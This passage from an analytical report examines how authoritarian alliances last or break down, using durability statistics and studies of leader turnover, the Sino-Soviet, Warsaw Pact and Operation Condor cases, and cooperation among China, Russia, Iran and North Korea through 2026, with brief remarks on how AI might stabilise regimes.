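The last row multiplies the two effects, as the model does. If AI kept every member's institutions as they were but did nothing about power shifts, the half-life would rise by about half, from 4.8 years to 7.4. That is still well short of the 13.9 years for an alliance with neither institutional change nor power shifts.

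The increase is steeper for violations alone. If we assume a hazard of 3 per cent a year and ignore other ways the alliance might end, the chance that a member breaks it within ten years is about 26 per cent. If both changes are in place from the start, that chance rises to about 74 per cent.

The starting rate matters a great deal, and it has changed over time. Jackson and Nei (2014) report in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* that an alliance that existed in a given year between 1816 and 1950 had a 69.5 per cent chance of still existing five years later. From 1950 to the early 2000s, the chance was 94.9 per cent. This implies that about 7 per cent of alliances ended each year in the earlier period and about 1 per cent in the later one. Neither rate is right for this example, because the figures cover every kind of ending, include alliances with many members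 and mix democracies with autocracies. But with a hazard of 1 per cent, the half-life would be about 69 years with neither change and about 24 years with both changes. The changes would still shorten the alliance's expected life by the same proportion, but it could easily outlast the rulers who signed it.

Jackson and Nei attribute much of the new stability to trade, which gives countries an economic reason to keep their allies and not to attack them. In their model, military motives alone cannot produce a stable network of alliances. States want to drop alliances that add nothing to their security, but with few alliances left, some states are open to attack by new coalitions. Adding nuclear weapons to the model does not make the network stable unless there is also trade. The number of democracies and other things also changed after 1945, so it is unclear from the history how much of the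 stability was due to trade.

The half-lives above assume a constant hazard, which is also a simplification. Bennett (1997), in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816–1984*, studied 207 alliances and found that they seemed to become more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. He had tested the idea that alliances become safer with age because allies build up shared institutions. If his result applies to authoritarian coalitions, a long record of cooperation is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, and the half-lives overstate how much longer old alliances will last.

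### When a new ruler has different backers

The scales that rate countries from autocracy to democracy miss much of what can change inside an authoritarian state. One general can overthrow another and bring a different ethnic group, region or faction to power without moving the country's score by two points. Looking at the ruler's support base is more direct.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001 and identifies when a new leader drew support from different groups than the previous one. In non-democracies, such changes were associated with decisions to break alliances before their scheduled end. They made no detectable difference in democracies, even though elections often bring in leaders with different supporters.

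This helps to explain why some successions worry an ally much more than others. Egypt's partners could expect much the same policy after Mubarak succeeded Sadat, but Iran's could not after clerics replaced the Shah. But a shared support base does not guarantee continuity. Sadat came from the same circle of officers as his predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and still renounced Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976.

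Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the idea to other areas of foreign policy. Using data from 1918 to 2018, they found that when a new support base came to power, democracies tended to be more consistent than autocracies in their military alliances, United Nations General Assembly votes and economic sanctions. In trade, both kinds of state were more likely to change course. In *New Rice book*, a Rice University article about the research, Leeds says that others will cooperate with a country only if they believe it will not abandon them after the next election or overthrow. She and Mattes also discuss whether political polarisation and the erosion of democracy could make countries such as the United States less consistent.

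*The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) compared trade between pairs of countries before and after a change of leader. Trade fell when an autocracy changed leaders but remained fairly steady when a democracy did. This contrast is sharper than the one Leeds and Mattes found. The two studies may disagree about democracies because McGillivray and Smith looked at leadership changes in general, whereas Leeds and Mattes singled out new leaders with different supporters.

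McGillivray and Smith also found that when trade between two countries had already fallen well below its usual level, a new autocratic leader tended to restore it. They theorize that foreign governments often direct their distrust at the leader who cheated them, so his successor can start afresh. Turnover in an autocracy can therefore help a coalition whose members have quarrelled, as well as harm one that is working well. Keeping rulers in office longer would reduce the harm but also prolong personal feuds.

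Bennett, by contrast, found no statistically significant relationship between regime change and the end of an alliance. Differences in method could explain this. Bennett divided each alliance's life into five-year periods and looked for a regime change within the same period, while Leeds and Savun compared each year with conditions when the alliance began. Bennett also did not separate violations from other endings, so a treaty that expires on schedule soon after a coup counts as an ending in his data, even if the coup had nothing to do with it. These are good reasons to give the later studies more weight, but the effect of domestic change evidently depends on how scholars measure it.

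Even if a change in its support base endangers an autocracy's alliances, decades may pass without one. Between such changes, those alliances could be as steady as a democracy's. The risk to an ally depends on how often power passes to a different group and how likely that group is to leave the alliance. The studies above deal mainly with the likelihood of leaving. AI could make the changes rarer if it helped the same party or family stay in power.

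### Lasting longer and keeping promises

An alliance is durable if it stays in force for a long time, and reliable if its members keep their promises when called on. It can be one without the other. Kenya had a mutual defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977 and 1978. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so Leeds and Savun's data show it continuing without a break. A three-year pact that both sides honour to the end is reliable, but would look much worse if judged only by its length. The alliances that ran to their scheduled end were the shortest-lived group in the table, averaging 7.9 years.

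This distinction matters to the argument over whether autocracies make bad allies. In Leeds and Savun's data, alliances with one democratic member had a 55 per cent lower risk of violation than alliances with none. But Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, looked at whether allies intervened in wars and concluded that democracies were less reliable. They suggest that regular changes of government and organised interest groups can make it hard for a democracy to keep its commitments. An autocrat who wants to help an ally may have fewer people to persuade.

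Gartzke and Gleditsch also offer a reason that democracies' alliances last longer. If other states doubt a democracy's informal promises, it has the most to gain from a formal treaty. Two autocracies may see less need to sign a treaty or keep one in force. The length of formal alliances would then partly reflect which states find treaties useful, making it a weaker measure of which ones keep their word.

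The two sides measure slightly different things. A government that stays out of an ally's war has not necessarily renounced the alliance, or even broken a promise. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some require only consultation. Leeds, Long and Mitchell took these terms into account in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) and found that states honoured their alliances 74.5 per cent of the time. Democracies often prefer treaties that commit them to consult instead of fight, so a study that counts every failure to intervene as unreliability will tend to make them look less reliable than they are.

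There may also be no real difference in reliability between democratic and authoritarian allies. Gibler and Nieman argue in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously* that democracy is partly a result of the same conditions that shape conflict, so treating it as just another cause in a model is misleading. When they also modelled how states develop, they found that democracies were no more reliable as allies than other regimes.

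There is better evidence that alliances between authoritarian states are vulnerable to particular changes, especially a new support base or a shift in power, than that these states desert one another just because they are authoritarian. The circumstances in which they sign may also matter. Gibler and Nieman found that alliances formed during a conflict were especially unreliable, and called them "scraps of paper". Two rulers who sign a defence treaty in the middle of a war may need each other badly then, but that is poor evidence that either will help in the next war.

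## How did earlier authoritarian blocs hold together or come apart?

The Sino-Soviet alliance, the Warsaw Pact and Operation Condor each joined authoritarian governments that feared the same enemies. The Sino-Soviet alliance ended with its two members fighting each other. The Warsaw Pact lasted until the Soviet Union was no longer willing to use force, then collapsed within two years. Operation Condor, a secret system for hunting exiles, stopped working while all its members were still under authoritarian rule.

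### China, the Soviet Union and the bomb

China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year alliance treaty in February 1950, a few months after the communists won China's civil war. Each promised to help the other "with all means at its disposal" if a third country invaded. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, use Chinese and Russian archives to trace the nuclear side of the alliance, and they read that phrase as a deliberate hint at Soviet nuclear protection. During Mao Zedong's visit for the treaty negotiations, Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet atomic test.

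Mao wanted China to have its own nuclear bomb. Nikita Khrushchev, who became Soviet party leader after Stalin's death in 1953, agreed in 1954 to help China with peaceful nuclear research. He was then competing with other Soviet leaders and wanted Mao's support. But when China asked for help with missiles in 1956, Soviet officials offered little more than teaching materials, some instructors and university places for 50 students.

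In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him. He sent an envoy to ask for Mao's backing and got it, and within weeks Soviet officials agreed to Chinese requests they had been putting off. An agreement that October promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help with missiles. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev was repaying Mao, an inference that rests largely on the very close timing. If they are right, insecure rulers are not always poor partners, because Khrushchev was generous when he was insecure and needed a foreign ally to help him survive at home. By 1959 his position was safe and he needed Mao less.

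Soviet nuclear and missile aid to China was substantial but limited. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, though Russian sources give the number as 640. Soviet lecturers could discuss only the 1951 bomb design, and the Soviets taught Chinese soldiers to fire the R-2, a missile the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who negotiated the aid, concluded that the Soviet Union meant to stay well ahead of China.

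In August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, which had a defence treaty with the United States. Mao had not consulted Khrushchev, who then had to publicly extend nuclear protection to an ally whose plans he did not know. During the crisis an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. The Chinese put off Soviet requests to examine it, and Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of data on a longer-range Soviet missile. The Sidewinder reached the Soviets months later, missing the sensor from its homing system.

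Soviet officials meanwhile kept finding reasons not to deliver the sample bomb. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom, then objected to its security, then approved it. According to a Russian account that Shen and Xia cite, the sample sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership refused, at least for the time being, to send China a prototype atomic bomb. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives its reasons. Soviet, American and British diplomats were negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva, and Soviet leaders feared that the Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned of the transfer. They also wrote that China would need at least two more years to make material for a bomb anyway, and that Soviet weapons would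 protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out.

Shen and Xia put more weight on the quarrels of 1958 and describe the refusal as retaliation. We can't tell from the dates whether they are right, because the Geneva talks also began in the autumn of 1958. The two governments also signed a further agreement on nuclear aid about five weeks after the shelling started, and in February 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to sell China new naval vessels and missiles. Khrushchev seems to have wanted to withhold the bomb without ending the alliance.

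If so, he failed. The two leaderships quarrelled face to face in October 1959, and by 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete that September, and another nine shut down because Soviet equipment and materials had stopped arriving. China still tested its first bomb in October 1964.

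Both countries then moved large forces to their border. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of men died in the fighting that month. Soviet officials later hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites. The 1950 treaty remained in force until 1980.

### Why the two fell out

Historians usually attribute the Sino-Soviet split to some mixture of ideology, rivalry over who should lead the communist world, and each partner's fear of what the other might do.

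Ideology divided China and the Soviet Union, but it does not explain the timing of their split very well. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 without warning the Chinese, and he wanted peaceful coexistence with the United States, which Mao came to regard as a betrayal of revolution. In November 1957 Mao told a conference in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. Khrushchev was shocked, yet Soviet nuclear aid to China continued smoothly for about another year.

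Fear fits the dates better, but Khrushchev may have feared two different things. The Russian diplomat and historian Roland Timerbaev thought he was afraid that China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the West, and the shelling of Jinmen makes this easy to believe. The historian Victor Gobarev emphasised China's growing power, and argued that Khrushchev came to see a real possibility that Mao would use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia think Gobarev's account needs to be re-examined using the newer archives. Their evidence for 1958 and 1959 mostly concerns Mao's recklessness and secrecy, so the fear of being dragged into a war probably mattered more to the decision about the bomb. Fear of China itself had become much more serious by 1969.

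Rivalry for leadership helps to explain why nobody repaired the damage. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties both claimed to interpret the same doctrine, so they could not easily tolerate disagreement without treating each other as heretics. Mao also resented Soviet proposals in 1958 for a joint submarine fleet and a joint radio station, which he saw as attempts to control China. The split outlasted Khrushchev's removal in October 1964, which suggests it was more than a feud between him and Mao. Premier Zhou Enlai flew to Moscow the next month to see what had changed, but went home without a reconciliation.

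The case also shows how hard it is to use a decisive technology to control an ally. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left the Soviet Union with no leverage. Soviet teachers had helped one Chinese institute grow from about 60 nuclear physicists to a staff of 6,000, and the Soviet Union could not take back what the staff had learned. A supplier keeps more control over things that need constant resupply, such as fuel or spare parts. Similarly, an AI supplier would keep more control by selling an ally access to a model on the supplier's own computers than by giving it a copy, which is very hard to take back.

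Giving China the sample bomb might not have saved its alliance with the Soviet Union. China would have had the weapon sooner, but the two countries would still have disagreed about Taiwan and the United States.

### The Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union had a kind of control over Eastern Europe that it never had over China. In May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO, it founded the Warsaw Pact with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. A Soviet marshal commanded the joint forces and Soviet troops had bases in several of the member states, although the treaty was formally a mutual defence agreement among equals.

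In October 1956, two Warsaw Pact members tested how much independence the Soviet Union would allow. Poland's communist party chose Władysław Gomułka as its leader without Soviet approval. Khrushchev flew to Warsaw while Soviet troops moved towards the city, but he accepted Gomułka after receiving assurances that Poland would stay in the alliance. In Hungary an uprising brought the reformer Imre Nagy to power, and on 1 November he announced that the country was leaving the pact and becoming neutral.

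On 30 October, Soviet leaders decided against further force in Hungary, but they changed their minds a day later. The Soviet army attacked Budapest on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled abroad. The Soviet Union replaced Nagy with János Kádár, who led the party until 1988. Mao's government helped Khrushchev handle the Polish and Hungarian crises. Shen and Xia see this as a reason Khrushchev became more willing to help China with missiles a few months later.

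In 1968 the Czechoslovak leader Alexander Dubček relaxed censorship and promised political reform, but he tried to avoid Nagy's mistake by insisting that his country would remain a loyal member of the pact. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded anyway on the night of 20 August. Evidently it was no longer enough for a member to be loyal to the alliance; it also had to keep a form of party rule that Soviet leaders found acceptable. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, openly defended intervention wherever socialism was in danger, a position that became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine.

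Force did not keep every Warsaw Pact member obedient to Moscow. Albania sided with China against the Soviet Union, stopped taking part in the pact in 1961 and formally left in September 1968. It shared no border with any other member, so an invasion would have been difficult. Romania refused to help invade Czechoslovakia but stayed in the pact. Its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, kept the party firmly in control at home, which gave Soviet leaders less reason to remove him.

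By 1981 the threat of a Soviet invasion was partly a bluff. Poland's government was struggling against Solidarity, an independent trade union with millions of members. At a meeting of the Soviet Politburo on 10 December, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, opposed sending troops even if Solidarity took power. Three days later Poland's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law. The public didn't know about the Politburo's discussion, and many Poles still expected an invasion if their own army failed.

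Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, publicly gave up the threat of invasion. He told the United Nations in December 1988 that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced that 50,000 Soviet troops would leave Eastern Europe. He wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and an invasion would have ruined both plans. Solidarity won a partly free election in Poland in June 1989 and led the government by September. Soviet troops did not intervene, and people elsewhere in the bloc concluded that Moscow would not use force to save their governments either. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and by June 1990 all six of the remaining Eastern European members had held contested elections.

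The Soviet guarantee helps explain why these rulers fell so quickly. It had protected them from their own publics for so long that some had little support at home, and a decision in Moscow removed that protection from all of them at once. But Soviet restraint cannot fully explain the speed, because Ceaușescu did not rely on Soviet troops, which had left Romania in 1958. His forces fired on crowds in December 1989, and he still fell within a week.

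The Warsaw Pact lasted longer than most of the regimes that had joined it. Its members had renewed it in 1985 for another twenty years, and Poland's first non-communist prime minister promised to respect his country's obligations. But the new governments no longer saw NATO as the enemy, and several were more worried about the Soviet Union. The members dissolved the joint military structure in March 1991 and the pact on 1 July.

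### Operation Condor

The intelligence services of South America's dictatorships cooperated in the 1970s because leftist opponents kept escaping across the borders. These states had no patron among them that could invade the rest. In November 1975, officers from Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay met in Santiago at the invitation of the DINA, Chile's secret police. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, quotes an agenda that proposed "something similar to INTERPOL", but against subversion. Argentina still had a civilian president when the officers met, and its armed forces took power four months later. Brazil joined in 1976, and Peru and Ecuador in 1978.

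Lessa (2025), in *The 50th anniversary of Operation Condor's founding meeting in Chile*, describes the system's four parts:

- **Condortel** carried secret messages between the members. Brazil supplied the encrypted network, according to The Nation (2025).
- **A data bank** in Santiago held the members' pooled intelligence files.
- **Condoreje** ran joint surveillance, kidnappings and secret prisons, with a command office in Buenos Aires.
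- **Teseo** was a squad of Argentine, Chilean and Uruguayan agents whose task was to kill exiles in Europe.

All this was cheap. The rules for Teseo, which the CIA obtained, required each member to contribute $10,000 and then $200 a month. The planners allowed $3,500 per agent for a ten-day mission, plus $1,000 for clothes on an agent's first mission.

The network's most notorious killing took place in Washington in September 1976, when a car bomb killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. The DINA agent who organised it, Michael Townley, had gone to Paraguay for false passports. Many of the operations in Europe failed, some after the CIA had warned the French authorities.

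Lessa's *Database on South America's Transnational Human Rights Violations* lists 805 victims from August 1969 to February 1981. It records 367 murders and enforced disappearances, 382 cases of illegal detention and torture, and 25 kidnapped children. Nearly half the victims were Uruguayan, and 559 of the cases took place in Argentina, where many exiles had gone. A case qualifies if two countries exchanged information about the victim, if foreign agents took part, or if the victim was forcibly sent home. Dinges lists 654 victims in *Transnational Repression*. Neither total is a death toll for Condor, because both include survivors and people seized before Condor was founded in November 1975.

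### Allies against exiles, enemies over islands

Three years after the Santiago meeting, Argentina and Chile almost went to war over Picton, Lennox and Nueva, three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of the continent. *Research Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, from 1978, puts their population at a dozen or so Chileans. Owning the islands could bring rights over a large area of the South Atlantic, and both governments had made it a matter of national pride. Arbitrators awarded the islands to Chile in May 1977. Argentina declared the award void the following January, and by November 1978 both countries were mobilising.

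On 12 December 1978 the foreign ministers of Argentina and Chile agreed within minutes that the Pope should mediate. President Jorge Videla of Argentina had approved the choice, but hours later the Argentine minister telephoned to say that the junta had stripped Videla of his authority. According to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Argentina*, General Roberto Viola told the American ambassador on 21 December that military action was the only option left. Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* cites a report that the invasion was due on 22 December and that bad weather delayed it by 24 hours. On the morning of 23 December, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, and in January they renounced the use of force.

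Condor could do little to prevent this. It gave its members a common list of enemies but no way to settle a border dispute. Intelligence officers ran it, while the pressure for war came from nationalists inside the Argentine junta. Laudy found that relatively moderate officials there took a harder line because they feared losing their posts. Threatening to end joint operations would not have deterred anyone much either, since by 1978 the regimes had killed, jailed or driven out most of the people they were hunting. Outsiders speculated that Peru and Bolivia might attack Chile if war came and that Brazil might then support Chile, which would have put Condor members on both sides.

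Argentina and Chile settled their dispute by treaty in November 1984, after Argentina's junta had fallen. Laudy's interviews with negotiators suggest that a settlement was impossible until Argentina had lost the Falklands War in 1982 and returned to democracy in 1983.

Lessa dates the end of Condor as a working multilateral system to late 1978. The Beagle crisis came at the same time and may have helped to break up the system, but operations between pairs of members continued until early 1981. In June 1980, according to the National Security Archive, the military government of Peru, another member, helped Argentine agents kidnap four Argentine militants living in exile in Lima.

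Exposure probably contributed to Condor's end. The Letelier bombing brought in the FBI, and Chile replaced the DINA with a new agency in 1977. One of the FBI's sources on Chile's role was an official in Argentina's presidential intelligence service, which shows that any partner can leak pooled secrets. The shortage of targets may have mattered most, because Condor's operations had peaked in 1976. Whatever the exact mix of causes, the fall of member regimes was not one of them.

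### The cases side by side

| | Sino-Soviet alliance | Warsaw Pact | Operation Condor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | The United States, until Soviet leaders sought better relations with it | NATO, and revolt at home | Leftist exiles and guerrillas, mostly defeated by 1978 |
| Dominance by one member | The Soviet Union was stronger but could not coerce China | The Soviet Union, through its army | None, though Chile took the lead |
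| Succession of rulers | Khrushchev's fall in 1964 repaired nothing | Gorbachev's arrival removed the threat of force | The 1976 coup in Argentina deepened cooperation |
| Sharing of technology | Nuclear training and equipment, but no sample bomb | Soviet weapons, with nuclear warheads in Soviet hands | Pooled files and encrypted communications |

A shared threat brought each group together, but the group weakened when its members defeated that threat or came to disagree about it. Condor's members needed one another less once they had crushed their opponents. Khrushchev and Mao disagreed about how dangerous it was to provoke an enemy that remained as strong as ever.

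Dominance by one member seems to have held blocs together most effectively while it lasted. The Warsaw Pact survived two major revolts, and neither of the other groups had any comparable way to stop a member from leaving. But dominance also makes a bloc depend on one government. A new ruler in Moscow mattered far more to the pact than a new ruler in Bucharest or Sofia could have. For the same reason, AI that kept the client regimes stable would do less for such a bloc than AI that kept its patron stable and willing to pay.

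Sharing technology did not reliably hold these blocs together. China used what it had learned from the Soviet Union to become independent, and the files shared through Condor did not calm a territorial dispute between members. The Soviet Union kept more control in Eastern Europe, where it retained custody of the warheads, but it also had an army there, so it is unclear how much the warheads mattered.

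Three selected cases cannot establish a general rule. All three come from the Cold War and ended, which is partly why historians can read so many of the documents. A fair test would also include alliances that survived, such as the one between China and North Korea. Their 1961 defence treaty, signed during China's quarrel with the Soviet Union, is still in force.

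## How strong is the alignment of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea?

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are the four states that Western analysts now most often treat as an authoritarian coalition. They have only two mutual defence pacts among them, North Korea's 1961 treaty with China and its 2024 treaty with Russia. None of the other three has promised to defend Iran, and none sent forces when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. But Russia and China have apparently helped Iran in less visible ways, and the four still cooperate after crises that could have divided them.

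### What they have promised one another

| Pair | Main agreement | Promise to fight |
|---|---|---|
| China and North Korea | Defence treaty, 1961 | Yes |
| Russia and North Korea | Partnership treaty, 2024 | Yes |
| Russia and Iran | 20-year partnership treaty, 2025 | No |
| China and Iran | 25-year cooperation agreement, 2021 | None known |
| China and Russia | Friendship treaty, 2001, and a "no limits" partnership, 2022 | No, only to consult |
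| Iran and North Korea | No defence treaty, but decades of missile cooperation | No |

In their 2025 treaty, Russia and Iran agreed to work together against common military threats and hold joint exercises (Free Malaysia Today, *Iran parliament approves strategic pact with Russia*, 2025), but they did not agree to defend each other. Hird thinks Russia probably feared being committed to a Middle Eastern war like the one that broke out five months after the signing (*The Israel-Iran War Rebalances the Adversary Entente*, Institute for the Study of War, mid-2025). Khrushchev similarly worried that Mao would draw the Soviet Union into a war over Taiwan.

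China's obligations to Iran are harder to determine. *Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?* (Gabuev and Umarov, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, describes a Chinese promise to invest $400 billion in return for uninterrupted oil. But the two governments released few details when they signed the deal, according to DW's *Iran, China sign 'strategic' deal in Tehran* (2021), so outsiders can't easily tell whether either is keeping its word.

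China, Russia and Iran may also have signed a three-way pact a few weeks before the 2026 war. Al Majalla's *China and Russia's calculated backing of Iran* reports the pact as fact but says it included no security guarantee, so it would not have entitled Iran to military help. The earliest account seems to be an opinion column of 29 January, *Iran, China and Russia sign trilateral strategic pact* (Solomon, 2026), and a news aggregator noted that only outlets without a reliability rating had carried the story. The pact is best treated as unconfirmed.

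### Drones, shells and oil

Much of the military trade among the four grew out of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Gabuev and Umarov report that Russia has bought more than $4 billion of Iranian weapons, mostly Shahed attack drones. In return, Iran got trainer jets, attack helicopters, armoured vehicles and rifles, but not the S-400 air defence systems or Su-35 fighters it had long asked for.

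Russia then learned to make the Shahed itself, and in June 2025 alone it launched 5,337 drones of that type at Ukraine. Iran had taught Russia to do without its help, much as the Soviet Union had done with China's nuclear scientists, although Iran, unlike the Soviet Union, was the weaker partner. By then Russia relied more on North Korea. Hird cites a sanctions-monitoring team's count of 9 million artillery rounds, at least 100 ballistic missiles and nearly 15,000 troops that North Korea had sent by late May 2025.

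Ukrainian intelligence expected another 25,000 to 30,000 North Korean soldiers. Most may never have come, because The Economist still put the total at about 16,000 in November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary, *A new ‘axis of evil’* (2026). North Korea receives money and defence technology in return for its soldiers. Russia has also been training North Korean troops to build and fly an Iranian-designed drone that contains Chinese parts, so all four states have been involved with the same weapon.

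China sells dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as drone components and chemicals for rocket fuel, but it avoids supplying Russia with weapons directly. It also keeps its sanctioned partners solvent. More than 95 per cent of trade between China and Russia is now in yuan and roubles, up from about 25 per cent five years ago, which makes it harder for Western governments to block payments. Iranian oil reaches Chinese ports on a "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade sanctions.

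Iran depends on its oil trade with China much more than China does, and China could replace the oil much more easily than Iran could find another buyer. Before the 2026 war, China bought about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day. According to Al Majalla, this made up about 13 per cent of China's crude imports but 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's oil export revenue. At an assumed price of $60 a barrel, it would be worth about $31 billion a year to Iran.

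### Partners who fell

Syria and Venezuela were not among the four, but both governments had reason to hope that members would protect them. Russia had sent its air force to save Bashar al-Assad's regime in 2015 and gained the use of bases on the Mediterranean. When rebels advanced in late 2024, Russia was preoccupied with Ukraine and did little to stop them. The regime fell, and Russia gave Assad refuge in Moscow. In October 2025, Putin received Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, at the Kremlin.

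Ryan Berg's *What Iran’s Isolation Says About Moscow and Beijing’s Commitment* (CSIS, mid-2025) considers what Iran's isolation meant for the rulers of Venezuela, Nicaragua and Cuba. Berg wrote that Russia and China gave assistance freely in calm periods, but he doubted that they would protect these rulers in an acute crisis so far from home. He was right about Venezuela, where neither Russia nor China intervened when American forces attacked in January 2026 and seized President Nicolás Maduro. Chatham House's *China’s economic statecraft has been exposed by US attacks on Iran* (2026) describes the attacks on Venezuela and Iran as a blow to Beijing's policy of building ties with rivals of the United States.

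Venezuela is weaker evidence about loyalty than Syria, because neither Russia nor China could have challenged American forces in the Caribbean. Russia had the bases and experience to fight in Syria, though few forces to spare.

### Two wars against Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites nine days later. Russia, China and North Korea condemned the strikes but did nothing else while the fighting lasted. Putin was trying to persuade President Trump to end American support for Ukraine, and China had close economic ties with Israel and the Gulf states. Hird adds that neither Russia nor China wanted Iran to have a nuclear weapon, so the damage partly suited them. She calls the four an entente, an understanding under which military help is possible but not promised.

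Iranian officials were openly disappointed. Hird cites a post in which Ali Motahari, a former deputy speaker of parliament, mocked Putin's talk of partnership because Russia had taken Iran's drones but refused to supply the S-400. Iran seemed to turn towards China, and anonymous sources told Middle East Eye that it had received Chinese air defence missiles in exchange for oil. But Iran did not break with Russia, and in December 2025 the two countries' foreign ministers signed a plan for consultations through 2028 (Iran International, *Iran, Russia sign cooperation agreement after talks in Moscow*).

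On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Russia and China condemned the attack and asked for an urgent meeting of the UN Security Council. On 11 March they abstained on a resolution condemning Iran's strikes on Arab states, although either could have vetoed it. In April they vetoed a resolution about escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that Iran had closed to most traffic.

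The war has stopped and restarted several times. Ceasefires took hold in April and June, but Trump said on 10 July that the second was over (Elimam, Abouhassira and Mills, 2026, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*). Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) describes a further truce in August that also brought no lasting agreement. Talks through Qatar ended in early November without a breakthrough, and in December Iran's foreign minister said Iran would not abandon negotiations (Vedomosti, 2026, *Аракчи*). Iran's regime has outlasted its ruler, and it still cooperates with Russia and China.

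### Did Iran's partners help it?

Gabuev and Umarov wrote on 10 March, eleven days into the war, that neither Moscow nor Beijing had offered Iran "any tangible support". They thought that Russia needed its modern weapons in Ukraine and that China had never intended to defend Iran. The United States gave out security guarantees during the Cold War because it needed allies against a clear enemy, and it cannot now withdraw them without damaging its reputation. China has seen the difficulties this causes and does not even officially use the word "ally".

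China also had other partners to consider in the Gulf, where Iran was bombing its neighbours. Saudi Arabia sells China more oil than Iran does, and China's trade with the United Arab Emirates is almost ten times its trade with Iran. Gabuev and Umarov argue that if the Iranian regime fell, its successor would still have to sell oil to China and buy Chinese technology. China has much less to fear from a revolution in Iran than the Gulf monarchies had from Bahrain's uprising in 2011, which they feared would spread to them, so it has less reason to protect the regime.

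A month later, Kurlantzick's *The Iran War Is Highlighting—and Expanding—Authoritarian Collaboration* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the article, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, China had provided satellite navigation, radar and electronic warfare technology since the war began and had continued to buy Iran's oil, while Russia had sent advanced drones and helped with targeting, cyberwarfare and electronic intelligence. Kurlantzick sees this as part of a wider trend that includes Russia's recent defence agreements with Myanmar and three military governments in West Africa. He cites the Authoritarian Collaboration Index as further evidence, but concedes that the network could not save Assad.

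The disagreement is easier to judge if we separate kinds of help and look at each on several dates.

| Help for Iran from Russia or China | June 2025 war | By 10 March 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own forces in combat | No | No | No |
| Finished weapons | None during the war, Chinese missiles reportedly afterwards | None confirmed | Reports of Russian drones and missiles, and 300 to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired missiles |
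| Targeting intelligence | None known | Reports of Russian help | Reports of Russian help and of Chinese satellite data |
| Vetoes in the Security Council | No | No | Yes, in April and September |

Gabuev and Umarov say that neither partner came to Iran's aid in a "forceful, kinetic, and undeniable way", and by that standard they are still right. They also mention the reports of Russian targeting data, so their dispute with Kurlantzick is partly about definitions. The two sides partly agree on what happened but disagree about how much it should count.

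The rest is largely about timing. If finished weapons count as tangible support, the March verdict was reasonable on the public evidence but looked out of date by the summer. In June, Western intelligence agencies assessed that Russian deliveries had helped Iran rebuild its missile stocks to about three-quarters of their pre-war size. The Wall Street Journal later reported about 1,300 Chinese shipments of drone and missile parts in the first half of the year, and in December it reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran with engines for intercontinental missiles. Some of this help may have started before outsiders knew of it, so early articles tend to understate it.

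The timing of some exports on Kurlantzick's list is also disputed, because other accounts say that China exported the radar and navigation equipment before the war. If so, those exports show that the two countries traded, but not that China took a risk for Iran once the bombing began. Chinese companies made some of the later sales, and it isn't always clear how much the government knew or approved.

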